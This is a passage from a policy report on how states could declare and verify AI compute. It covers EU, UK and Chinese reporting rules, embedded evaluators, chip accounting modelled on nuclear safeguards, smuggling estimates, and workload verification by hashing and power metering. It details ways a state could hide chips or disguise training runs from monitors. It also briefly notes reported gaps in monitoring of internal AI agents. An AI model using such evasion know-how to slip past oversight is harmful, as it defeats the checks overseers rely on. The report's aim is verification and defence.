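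The notice falls short of the advance warning in Daley's reference agreement. State A's average site would pass 10^25 operations on the fourth day of a run. A developer that claimed not to have known this beforehand could wait until the eighteenth day to notify the Commission, after a run of 4 × 10^25 operations had ended. Developers plan their compute budgets, so the claim would rarely be believable, but the law does not clearly require notice before a run starts.

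Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, seek access to source code, restrict or withdraw a model from the market, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No other authority discussed here has a comparable legal right to check what a frontier developer tells it about training. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the European market, and it is debatable how far its duties cover a model that a company in California uses only in-house.

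A separate European rule, made to save energy, requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their power capacity and consumption every year, but not their chips. The 30,000 H100s that could hide a forbidden run in State A would need roughly 40 megawatts, 80 times the reporting threshold. A monitor could therefore use the energy reports to decide where to ask about chips.

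### Britain and China

Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023 within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, is one of the most experienced public testing bodies. Developers give it models by agreement, often before release, and it runs its own tests and publishes some of the results. It has no statutory powers, so a developer that declined to cooperate would break no law. The arrangement works as long as companies value the institute's advice or good opinion, which is a weak basis for a declaration that other states are supposed to rely on.

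Reporting is compulsory in China, but a model that is very good at breaking into computers could pass the required security assessment. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require this assessment, and a filing with the cyberspace authorities, for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise the public. In practice, companies complete both steps before launch, and officials test the service. The national standard for the assessment lists 31 kinds of risk, from content that offends "core socialist values" to discrimination and breach of trade secrets, and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions.

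The measures do not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China, including internal models. Officials may require providers of covered services to explain the source, scale and type of their training data and how their algorithms work. Incidents fall under general cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, which give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a relatively major incident and other network operators four. These are the shortest deadlines described here. The rules cover harm to networks, data and services, so they would apply to an AI agent that attacked a hospital's computers, but probably not to one that deceived its developers during a test.

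### The existing data set against the quantities

| Quantity | Source | Who reports, and when | Compulsory? | Who may see it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | US export records | Exporters, when applying for a licence and shipping | Yes | Federal agencies | Officials visit some buyers |
| Chips, indirectly | EU energy reports | Data centres above 500 kW, yearly | Yes | EU and national authorities; the public sees totals | Mostly self-reported |
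| Training runs | EU AI Act | Developers, within two weeks of passing 10^25 operations or knowing they will | Yes, for the EU market | Commission | Commission, on demand |
| Evaluations | CAISI agreements | Five developers, before and after release | No | Federal government | CAISI runs tests |
| Evaluations | Order 14409 | Participating developers, up to 30 days before release | No | Group led by the NSA | Government testers, by classified methods |
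| Evaluations | UK institute | Cooperating developers, often before release | No | The institute; it publishes part | The institute runs tests |
| Evaluations, mainly of content | China's Interim Measures | Providers of public services, before launch | Yes | Cyberspace authorities | Authorities test services |
| Automated AI R&D | No law; METR's work at Anthropic | Anthropic, by agreement | No | METR; the public sees a redacted version | METR |
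| Internal models | California's SB 53 | Large developers, every three months, as a risk summary | Yes | Office of Emergency Services | No inspectors |
| Incidents | California's SB 53 | Developers, within 15 days or 24 hours | Yes | Same office; yearly totals for the public from 2027 | No inspectors |
| Incidents | New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, within 72 hours, from 2027 | Yes | State office | State office can ask for more |
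| Incidents | EU AI Act and code | Developers, within 2 to 15 days | Yes | Commission and national authorities | Commission |
| Incidents | China's cybersecurity rules | Network operators, within 1 to 4 hours | Yes | Cyberspace authorities and police | Authorities |
| Weight protection | EU AI Act and code | Developers, in a report on each model | Yes | Commission | Commission, on demand |

### Evaluators inside the company

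The row on automated AI R&D is the emptiest, yet it covers what companies' own staff know most about. An embedded evaluator could help to fill it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that such a person, unlike an outside tester, can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy it, and talk to employees. CAISI receives a model when the company thinks it is ready, but an embedded evaluator might learn before then that the model exists and that staff have been using it for twelve weeks.

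Anthropic began to act on its commitment on 18 September, when it named the consultancy Accenture as a partner. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. In the announcement, Anthropic concedes that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. It also says that pooled or government funding would be better, but it is paying the firm that will evaluate it, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

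In October Anthropic went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and that the company was also working with SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, published by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station in the largest banks. The comparison is only partial, because a bank examiner works for a public authority with legal power over the bank, while METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it. No government receives METR's findings before the public does.

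How much anyone else can learn depends on the terms of redaction. Under the October arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require METR to remove material in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged documents and details of model architecture. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR had begun its assessment of research acceleration in August on looser terms, without fixed categories. In the published version, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they protected. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

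An American reader can ask Congress to obtain the missing pages, but a foreign government cannot. It may also have AI developers of its own, from whom Anthropic meant to keep the material. Anthropic also says it cannot publicly share some compute and training information, which belongs in the first rows of State A's form. Embedded evaluation as Anthropic now practises it can therefore give the world a respected opinion on how fast research is moving, but not the chip counts that a foreign reviewer would want to compare with that opinion.

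A company that reports every incident it has recorded may still report too few, because its monitoring can miss some. In October, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents.

Each company still chooses whether to embed outside evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive makes embedded evaluators one of five principles for a federal law, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on recursive self-improvement and a managed pace of development. A national authority should want embedding to be a legal duty because the company with the most to hide is the least likely to admit evaluators voluntarily.

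### What each government could declare today

The United States could fill in the evaluation row for the developers that CAISI tests, and could report its chip exports. If State A had American laws, its authority would not know the national chip total, would have no right to be told about the three large training runs, and could not report what share of research compute the agents used. California's office might hold a risk summary covering the two internal models. It might have received no reports of the four incidents, because the law defines incidents narrowly.

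European law would yield more information about the same country. The Commission would hold notices of all three runs, if the developers meant to sell the models in Europe, and probably reports of some incidents and descriptions of how the weights were protected. It would lack the chip count and the figures on automation. But a declaration covers activity on a state's own territory, and most of the models reported to the Commission come from data centres outside Europe. The Commission is therefore better equipped to check an American declaration than to write a long one of its own.

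Britain could contribute test results, mostly on foreign companies' models. China could list its public AI services, content test results and cybersecurity incidents. Its government has wide powers to demand information from companies and owns some of the largest data-centre operators, so it could probably fill in more of the form within months if its leaders wished, though outsiders would then have to decide whether to believe the information.

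Sending any of this information abroad is a separate legal step. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars public disclosure of licence records unless the Commerce Secretary finds that release is in the national interest, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' confidential data without legal authority. California's law lets the state pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. Test results under Order 14409 may be classified. Companies gave Britain's institute information in confidence, so it would presumably need their consent to share it abroad.

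China's Data Security Law forbids giving data stored in the country to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval, and its state secrets law is much broader. The government that would sign the declaration also grants the approval, so neither law would prevent a declaration it wanted to make.

The EU has the most explicit route for sharing confidential information abroad. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission to exchange it with regulators in other countries that have signed an arrangement guaranteeing adequate secrecy. An international secretariat is not another country's regulator, so sharing with one would require an amendment to the article or a treaty to supplement it.

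The nearest thing to a channel between Washington and Beijing is an incident hotline, which Amodei welcomes in a footnote. The White House took steps to establish it during a Chinese state visit in September. A hotline lets officials send warnings, but it does not authorise them to send a company's records. For chemical weapons, Congress passed an implementing law in 1998 that allows the government to give companies' confidential information to the convention's secretariat and protects it from public release, but there is no such law for AI.

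## How far can a declared count of chips be trusted?

State A declares 1.4 million chips at 40 sites. Most other entries in its declaration depend on this count, because the number of chips limits what its developers could have trained. Nuclear inspectors have spent half a century checking declared stocks of nuclear material, which is much harder to count than chips. Most of their method and some of its weaknesses carry over to chips.

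### Balancing the books for plutonium

The operator of a nuclear plant divides it into areas and records everything that enters or leaves each one. From time to time staff also measure what is physically there. The opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and other decreases, gives the amount the records predict. Subtracting the measured closing stock leaves the material unaccounted for (MUF). In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA writes this as

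MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where PB is the opening stock, X all increases, Y all decreases and PE the closing stock. A positive result means that material is missing, and a negative one means that the plant holds more than its records predict.

The Rokkasho plant in Japan separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. According to figures from CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, the plant began 2007 with 737 kg of plutonium, separated another 1,880 kg and shipped none. About 4 kg decayed or went into waste, so roughly 2,613 kg should have remained at the end of the year. The operator reported 2,612 kg, a shortfall of 1.3 kg before rounding.

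The measurements are less exact than that result suggests. The IAEA expects a balance at such a plant to have an uncertainty (one standard deviation) of 1 per cent. On 1,880 kg that is about 19 kg, so the plant could easily have lost 10 kg and still reported 1.3 kg.

The agency judges such losses against a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The figures allow for losses in manufacture, so a bomb itself can contain less.

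Inspectors also have to detect missing material before a state can turn it into a weapon. The IAEA estimates that a state would need 7 to 10 days to make plutonium metal into metal weapon parts, one to three weeks for pure plutonium compounds, one to three months for plutonium still in used fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, explains that detection time should roughly match these estimates, which assume that the state has already built the other parts of the weapon. The agency's traditional detection goals are one month for separated plutonium, three months for used fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. The one-month goal is longer than the time a state would need to convert plutonium metal.

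At a large plant, a small percentage error can hide a large loss. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year with a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent (one standard deviation), accountancy alone cannot rule out the loss of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of wrongly accusing a plant and a 5 per cent chance of missing a theft, a yearly balance will reliably reveal only losses above about 3.3 standard deviations, which is roughly 260 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

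Closing the balance every month helps, since 1 per cent of a month's plutonium is less than 7 kg. The benefit is smaller than that figure implies, because an instrument that reads slightly low will do so every month, and material in pipes and tanks is hard to measure while the plant is running. The IAEA therefore adds cameras and seals, which can show that someone moved material even when measurements miss it.

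### The missing plutonium at Tokai

In January 2003 a Japanese official disclosed that an older plant at Tokai had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since 1977. The gap was nearly 3 per cent of the 6,890 kg the plant had produced, and Dawn reported that it was enough for 25 bombs. By April the government had cut the figure to 59 kg and blamed a calculation error, according to The Japan Times (2003). UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reports that the IAEA found the plant had measured some of its material incorrectly. Inspectors had visited since 1977, but they and Japan did not agree on random sampling of the plant's highly radioactive liquid waste until 1996. The agency said it remained confident that nobody had diverted any material.

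The explanation is plausible, but the remaining 59 kg was still more than seven significant quantities, so the agency's confidence must have rested on evidence beyond the plant's own balance. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) reports that in 1994 officials had found about 70 kg of missing plutonium at Tokai as dust inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle it. The Los Angeles Times' *Plant Can’t Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium* reports that Britain's Sellafield plant later listed nearly 30 kg as missing, which the authorities there called an accounting issue "within international standards". Inspectors who have seen several such gaps turn out to be harmless may be slow to suspect the next one, and a state could exploit that to steal plutonium.

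### The same balance for chips

Chips are easier to account for than nuclear powders and liquids because inspectors can count them. The IAEA treats countable items, such as fuel assemblies, differently from powders and liquids. Where a plant holds only items, the material unaccounted for should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. A 1 per cent gap in a chip inventory means that somebody has made a mistake or lied, whereas a gap of that size in a plutonium balance may come from unavoidable measurement error.

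Suppose State A began the quarter with 1.34 million physical chips, received 130,000, shipped 10,000 abroad and scrapped 60,000. According to its records, it should now have the 1.4 million chips it declared. If inspectors counted 1,386,000, then 14,000 chips, or 1 per cent, would be unaccounted for. At State A's average of 2.14 H100-equivalents per chip, these would equal 30,000 H100s. They would equal only about 4,400 if they were all A100s, an older Nvidia model, and about 32,000 if they were all Google's TPUv7, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* rates at about 2.3 H100s each. Inspectors therefore need a separate balance for each type of chip.

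At the speed assumed for State A, 30,000 H100s would reach its reporting threshold in about 97 days. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 30,000 chips, 10^15 operations a second, 40% use | 97 days |
| 50% use | 77 days |
| 30% use | 129 days |
| 20% use, for example across poorly linked sites | 193 days |
| 8-bit arithmetic, about twice as fast | 49 days |
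| Error of 3%, or 90,000 chips | 32 days |
| Error of 0.1%, or 3,000 chips | 2.6 years |

The 8-bit row uses the H100's rated speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second, as listed in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A reviewer who assumes that a cheater would train in the slower 16-bit format could overestimate the time available by a factor of two.

No fixed number of chips corresponds to 8 kg of plutonium, because a hidden chip keeps working. A state can complete the run with many chips in a short time or with fewer chips over a longer one. It would need about 32,000 H100-equivalents to finish between two quarterly counts, but only 7,900, about a quarter of 1 per cent of State A's stock, to finish between two yearly counts. Quarterly balances accurate to 1 per cent would therefore only just be good enough on the first set of assumptions, and not good enough if the state used 8-bit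 arithmetic. They would also achieve little if the secretariat left a discrepancy unresolved from one quarter to the next, as happened for years at Tokai.

### How much do outsiders already know?

A reviewer might try to check State A's total against sales. 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan, which helped Epoch AI estimate each country's share from customs records. China has about 18 per cent of the chips but only about 10 per cent of the computing power. A treaty that counted only physical chips would therefore overstate China's capacity relative to the United States'.

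The world total is less certain. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. In August, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported Epoch figures that imply a total of about 44 million, since some 60 very large data centres had 12 million, or roughly 27 per cent of deployed compute. Some of those sites were still under construction, so the working total may be smaller. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, equal to more than half of State A's stock.

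Such estimates can help reveal only grossly false declarations. Epoch AI infers Nvidia's chip numbers from Nvidia's revenue and estimated prices. For one model in one quarter of 2022, Epoch AI gives a range of 113,423 to 191,482 chips. An estimate of State A's stock with the same relative width would run from about 2.3 million to 3.9 million H100-equivalents, a range far wider than the error that matters, which is 30,000. Sales figures may also record delivery to a server assembler weeks or months before the chips are put to use in somebody else's data centre.

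### Smuggled chips

Many chips have gone missing after that first delivery. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into the country by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute. If those chips were in one place and worked as assumed for State A, they could perform 10^26 operations in under five days.

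The 90 per cent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because nobody knows how much smuggling escapes notice. Epoch started from court cases and press investigations involving nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then allowed for false allegations and undetected shipments. Its median guess, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, was that outsiders detect a quarter of the trade. This method gave about 530,000. As a cross-check, Epoch multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by their likely sales and got about 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, but the two estimates are not fully independent, since some of the same chips may appear in both sets of evidence.

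The largest case involves the American server maker Supermicro. Prosecutors accuse several employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion through a front company. The indictment explicitly places $510 million of these servers in China. Courts have yet to test most of the allegations Epoch uses.

Another case closely resembles a nuclear material balance with material unaccounted for. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and late 2025, according to press reports that Epoch quotes. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, been in storage or been missed in the count, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none.

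More than a year later, nobody has publicly settled the matter. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation. Malaysia's trade ministry said in November that it was working with customs to find out whether Megaspeed's local unit had re-exported any chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Fortune (2025) reported that Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips as early as March 2025. Megaspeed says that it cooperated with American inspections, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). It has also hired a law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, which suggests that it did not have a working register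 of them.

Nuclear accountants also compare what the sender of a shipment recorded with what the receiver measured. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* does this with customs data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference does not prove smuggling, since customs offices may classify or value the same goods differently. Any smuggling would have broken American law but not Chinese law, so Chinese officials had little reason to hide the imports, and the difference was visible in the data. They might have a reason to hide them under a treaty that required China to declare its chips.

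The smuggling record is an imperfect guide to treaty cheating for the same reason. These traders evaded a foreign law that the receiving country did not want to enforce. A government that had agreed to count its chips could make private smuggling much harder, or it could use the smugglers to build an undeclared stock.

### Registers and spot checks

A register would list each chip by serial number and record its type, owner and site from manufacture to disposal. Manufacturers' records already do part of this. When a server with banned Nvidia chips was found in Shanghai, its Taiwanese maker could say that it had shipped the machine to Malaysia, as TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) reports. A register would also record every later move and show who was last responsible for the chips.

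If the chips have serial numbers, inspectors can check a random sample instead of all 1.4 million. If 1 per cent of the listed chips are missing or are dummies, the chance that a random sample of *n* listed chips includes none of them is about 0.99^*n*, which falls below 5 per cent at 299 chips. Finding a shortfall of 0.1 per cent with the same confidence would take a sample of about 3,000, which is still manageable. Inspectors would have to choose the sample themselves and reach the chips before anyone could rearrange them. The IAEA warns that a state may borrow material from another plant during an inspection, but a borrowed chip would have the wrong serial number.

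With modest effort, inspectors can be fairly confident that a list of chips is correct. They can be much less confident that it is complete, because a sample drawn from the list will never include a chip that State A left off it. One remedy is to search for hidden sites. Another is to start the register at the factory, so that a state has to account for every chip it received.

The difficulty is the chips sold before the register began. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued, then after one year of registration the older chips would account for 40 per cent of all the compute ever sold, falling to 16 per cent after two years and 6 per cent after three. But many of those chips would still be working, since Epoch puts a typical lifespan at three to six years. A government that joined today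 could therefore keep an unregistered reserve into the 2030s.

A state can also remove chips from the register while they still work. With that lifespan and a steady stock, State A would retire between 58,000 and 117,000 chips a quarter, and it could hide 14,000 working chips among them by recording those as scrap too. The IAEA's standard examples of false accounting include overstated discards. Inspectors would have to watch retired chips being destroyed or collect their remains.

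### Tags and location checks

A printed serial number proves little if someone can copy it onto a dummy. A tamper-evident tag breaks when someone removes it and has a pattern that is hard to reproduce, which inspectors can compare with an earlier photograph. At some reactors, inspectors need not re-examine the fuel in a core that has stayed under their seal since the last check, and they could treat a sealed rack of servers the same way. But technicians open racks much more often than reactor cores. If 5 per cent of State A's chips failed each year, staff would replace about 190 a day, and each repair would break a seal for an innocent reason. Inspectors would need a record of every repair and the failed chip itself.

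Tags are useful only when an inspector is there to read them, but location checks could work from a distance. Scher and Thiergart describe chips, or small processors added beside existing ones, that answer signals from servers around the world. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 km away. A cheat can delay the answer but cannot shorten the time the signal needs to travel.

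The chip signs each answer with a private key, a secret number stored in its hardware. Anyone who extracted the key could install it in another machine near the expected site and move the real chip elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart regard this as the main security problem. Better protection would probably require new hardware. They would combine location checks with a secure supply chain. They also note that low-tech inspections using counts and cameras could begin immediately if states allowed access.

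Location checks suit export controls better than an agreement like State A's. They could reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia was responding from Shanghai, but they may not reveal that State A had moved one from a declared site to an undeclared hall 50 km away. If a chip stops responding, it is also hard to tell whether its owner has scrapped it, switched it off or taken it somewhere secret.

### Gathering chips at declared sites

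*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) makes a more drastic proposal, which is to prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At State A's assumed speed, they would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, the most the draft agreement would allow for any training run, and about 500 years to reach 10^26.

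Consolidation changes what inspectors have to prove. If they find 2,000 chips in an unlisted warehouse, the state has broken the rule, whatever the chips were used for. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the draft to stop the development of superintelligence, and it accepts serious drawbacks for that purpose, including costs to industry and a risk of leaking sensitive information. The same limit would be hard to justify in a reporting agreement. State A's large developers already work at the 40 declared sites, so the burden would fall mainly on universities, hospitals and small companies with a few servers of their own.

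A limit of 1,000 H100-equivalents would spare most of them. A single holding of that size would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 operations, but thirty working together would need about three months, if the links between them were fast enough. State A would therefore still have to register the chips in the smaller holdings, so that inspectors could see whether one buyer controlled all thirty.

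## Can outsiders check what declared chips are used for?

State A's three declared training runs used 11 per cent of the capacity of its 1.4 million chips. Because the same chips can train models and serve customers, inspectors who had confirmed every chip would still not know how State A had used the other 89 per cent. Specialists call the attempt to find out "workload verification".

Scher and Thiergart call the goal "compute accounting". The operator of a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, outsiders check the register, and the operator then shows that the unaccounted-for chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. At the speed assumed for State A, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 1.1 per cent of the national stock's capacity for a quarter, so State A would have to account for almost 99 per cent of its chip time, including idle time, to rule out even one such run.

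Yonadav Shavit proposed an early scheme of this kind in his 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a language model. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory. The developer would keep enough records of each training run to show inspectors how it produced those weights, and governments would monitor the supply of chips to stop anyone building up an untracked stock. Later proposals keep much of this approach but move parts of the system off the chip, where an operator has less chance to interfere.

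### Fingerprints and recomputation

An operator can hand over cryptographic fingerprints, or hashes, of its records every day and keep the records themselves. A hash is a short number that a standard formula produces from a file. Anyone who has the file can recalculate the number, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the number, and changing a single character in the file gives a different result. Weeks later, a reviewer picks some hashes at random and the operator must produce the matching files. If the operator has changed those files since, the hashes will not match. A trusted computer then repeats the recorded work, and the reviewer compares the results.

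*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes taking the fingerprints at the edge of the data centre. Taps on every cable to the outside world feed a device that fingerprints the traffic. The device also evens out the timing of messages and rewrites the technical headers in which an operator could hide information. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the reviewer, so the operator can confirm that only fingerprints leave. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus comparatively cheap parts. The operator would also have to store its traffic for as long as the agreement required, and somebody would have to guard the building against untapped cables.

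Network taps at the edge of a data center make it hard to get the results of an undeclared run out unnoticed, but they do not stop the run itself. Detection at that point may come too late for an agreement meant to give advance warning.

Rounding also complicates recomputation. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different sum, and on a busy server the order keeps changing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model received the same input 1,000 times, always chose its most likely next token, and still produced 80 different outputs. A reviewer who expected identical outputs would accuse an honest operator almost immediately.

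Their solution has both sides use the same random numbers when choosing each token. More than 98 per cent of tokens then match exactly, and the size of the remaining mismatches shows whether something is wrong. Within 300 tokens, the method reliably detected that a provider had swapped in a heavily compressed version of the model. It adds no computing for the provider, and the reviewer needs less chip time than the provider did, since a model can process a finished text several times faster than it can write one. When the two sides used different types of chip, however, harmless differences made the smallest deviations harder to detect for one of the models.

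*DiFR* deals with inference. For training, *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) measured how much recomputed weights differed from the recorded ones. The errors were small, but they grew with the length of the stretch recomputed. Taking fingerprints less often saves the operator time, but the reviewer then has to recompute a longer stretch and tolerate more error. A match shows that the declared program ran, but the reviewer still has to decide whether that program counts as training. A match on one task also does not show what else the chips were doing.

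Two rival governments must both believe that the trusted computer neither leaks information nor reports false results. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a design meant to reduce the need for shared trust. The design separates the fast machines that repeat the work from very simple devices that do the fingerprinting and comparison and control what information gets out. It also puts the evaluation in rooms with no network connection.

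Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for the trusted computer. The operator proves mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its contents. Karvonen and colleagues report that the proof for a single token from a small model, with 7 billion weights, took about 2,646 seconds. Random sampling would reduce the number of proofs a reviewer needs, but each proof still takes too long for the method to be practical for frontier models yet.

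Any hidden training run must also store its half-trained weights, so a verifier could require the operator to erase a machine's memory periodically and prove that it had done so. *Memory Wipes*, by the British hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, estimates that wiping a GB200, one of Nvidia's newer systems, would take about 24 hours because writing to its disks is slow. Wiping a compute tray without the disks would take about 43 minutes. A daily 43-minute wipe would take up 3 per cent of the machine's working time, and a weekly 24-hour wipe 14 per cent.

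### Meters on the power supply

Chips draw power in different patterns during training and inference, and an inspector can measure the current in a cable without access to the operator's software. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings as it ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The most recognisable feature was a brief dip in power draw at the end of each training step, when the chip updates the model's weights.

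Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training, each against a classifier trained on the other three but not on that one. The classifier detected at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises but only 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the dip raised detection under the fourth to at least 98 per cent. The disguises reduced the operator's training speed by 28 to 69 per cent.

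A classifier of this kind depends on examples of cheating, and a state may invent a disguise that nobody has recorded. The detector in Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) instead learns only what the declared work looks like and flags everything else. Scher and Thiergart had thought it difficult to classify a hostile state's work from power readings, but possibly feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the operator's code to record labelled examples. Kimpson's experiment comes close to testing that idea. On one H200, the detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. It wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of the five-second windows of declared text generation.

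The detector's weak point is the recordings it learns from. If inspectors forget to record one kind of declared work, the detector usually raises constant alarms, which reveal the mistake. But if the operator trains a model during the recording, the detector can miss later training and raise no alarm. Kimpson concludes that inspectors must witness the recordings and then test the detector with training they arrange themselves. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, so the operator should have a chance to explain it before anyone alleges a violation, as with an anomaly in nuclear accounts.

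His experiment used a single chip and a model with 168 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model has. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, most of it idle time. At that rate, probes on all 1.4 million of State A's chips would raise about 160,000 false alarms an hour.

A meter on a whole building produces far fewer false alarms. In large training runs, the chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, and this rhythm shows up in the site's total power. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) present a method that follows the rhythm even as it drifts. In simulations, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute observations, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The best disguise they found escaped detection in up to 73 per cent of observations. Over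 a full day, the method still caught at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, which would mean about four false alarms a quarter across 40 sites. In small-scale tests, the disguise also nearly doubled the computing needed for the same result, and more than tripled it in the worst case.

These figures all come from simulated power data, in which the hidden run used 90 per cent of the computing power behind the meter. A run that used only a small share of a busy site's computing power would be harder to find. Other work with a similar pattern of power use also sets off the alarm, as would declared training, so the method best suits sites that claim to do only inference.

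Could a meter simply show how much computing took place? Every operation uses energy, so the total ought to set a limit. The same three researchers worked out that limit in another study, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). In simplified notation, it is

hidden operations ≤ [(r_max − r_min) × D + S] / h

where D is the number of declared operations, r_max and r_min are the most and least energy that one of them could plausibly need, S is the uncertainty about cooling and other overheads, and h is the least energy a hidden operation could need. An operator that does its declared work more frugally than the reviewer assumes has energy left over for something else. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

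Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips showed that, in the worst case, hidden work could amount to 1.16 times the chips' full capacity in the declared number format. The ratio can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster format. When the reviewer could also repeat the declared work and impose further restrictions, the maximum fell to 0.059 of that capacity. For State A, 5.9 per cent of a quarter's capacity is about 5.5 × 10^26 operations, enough for five undeclared runs at the threshold. An energy total can support other evidence, but it would not by itself show that State A had declared all its work.

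Taps on the cables between chips could in principle reveal more, because they capture the data the chips exchange while they work. Cankaya argues in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers could retrofit taps both inside any AI data centre and at its edge. But Baker and colleagues list two unsolved tasks: building or finding suitable taps, and proving from the captured data that a cluster ran only the claimed work.

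### Chips that report on their own use

Every modern Nvidia data-centre chip already measures its own power draw, temperature, memory use and data traffic. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses these measurements, read once a second on nine types of chip, to detect training. It caught 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work. Against the hardest disguised workloads, its accuracy was between 43 and 87 per cent. The readings do not slow the chip or expose the model, and a cloud company could use them today to check its customers' workloads. But a state that controls its own machines could report false readings, so an international reviewer would need hardware that prevents this.

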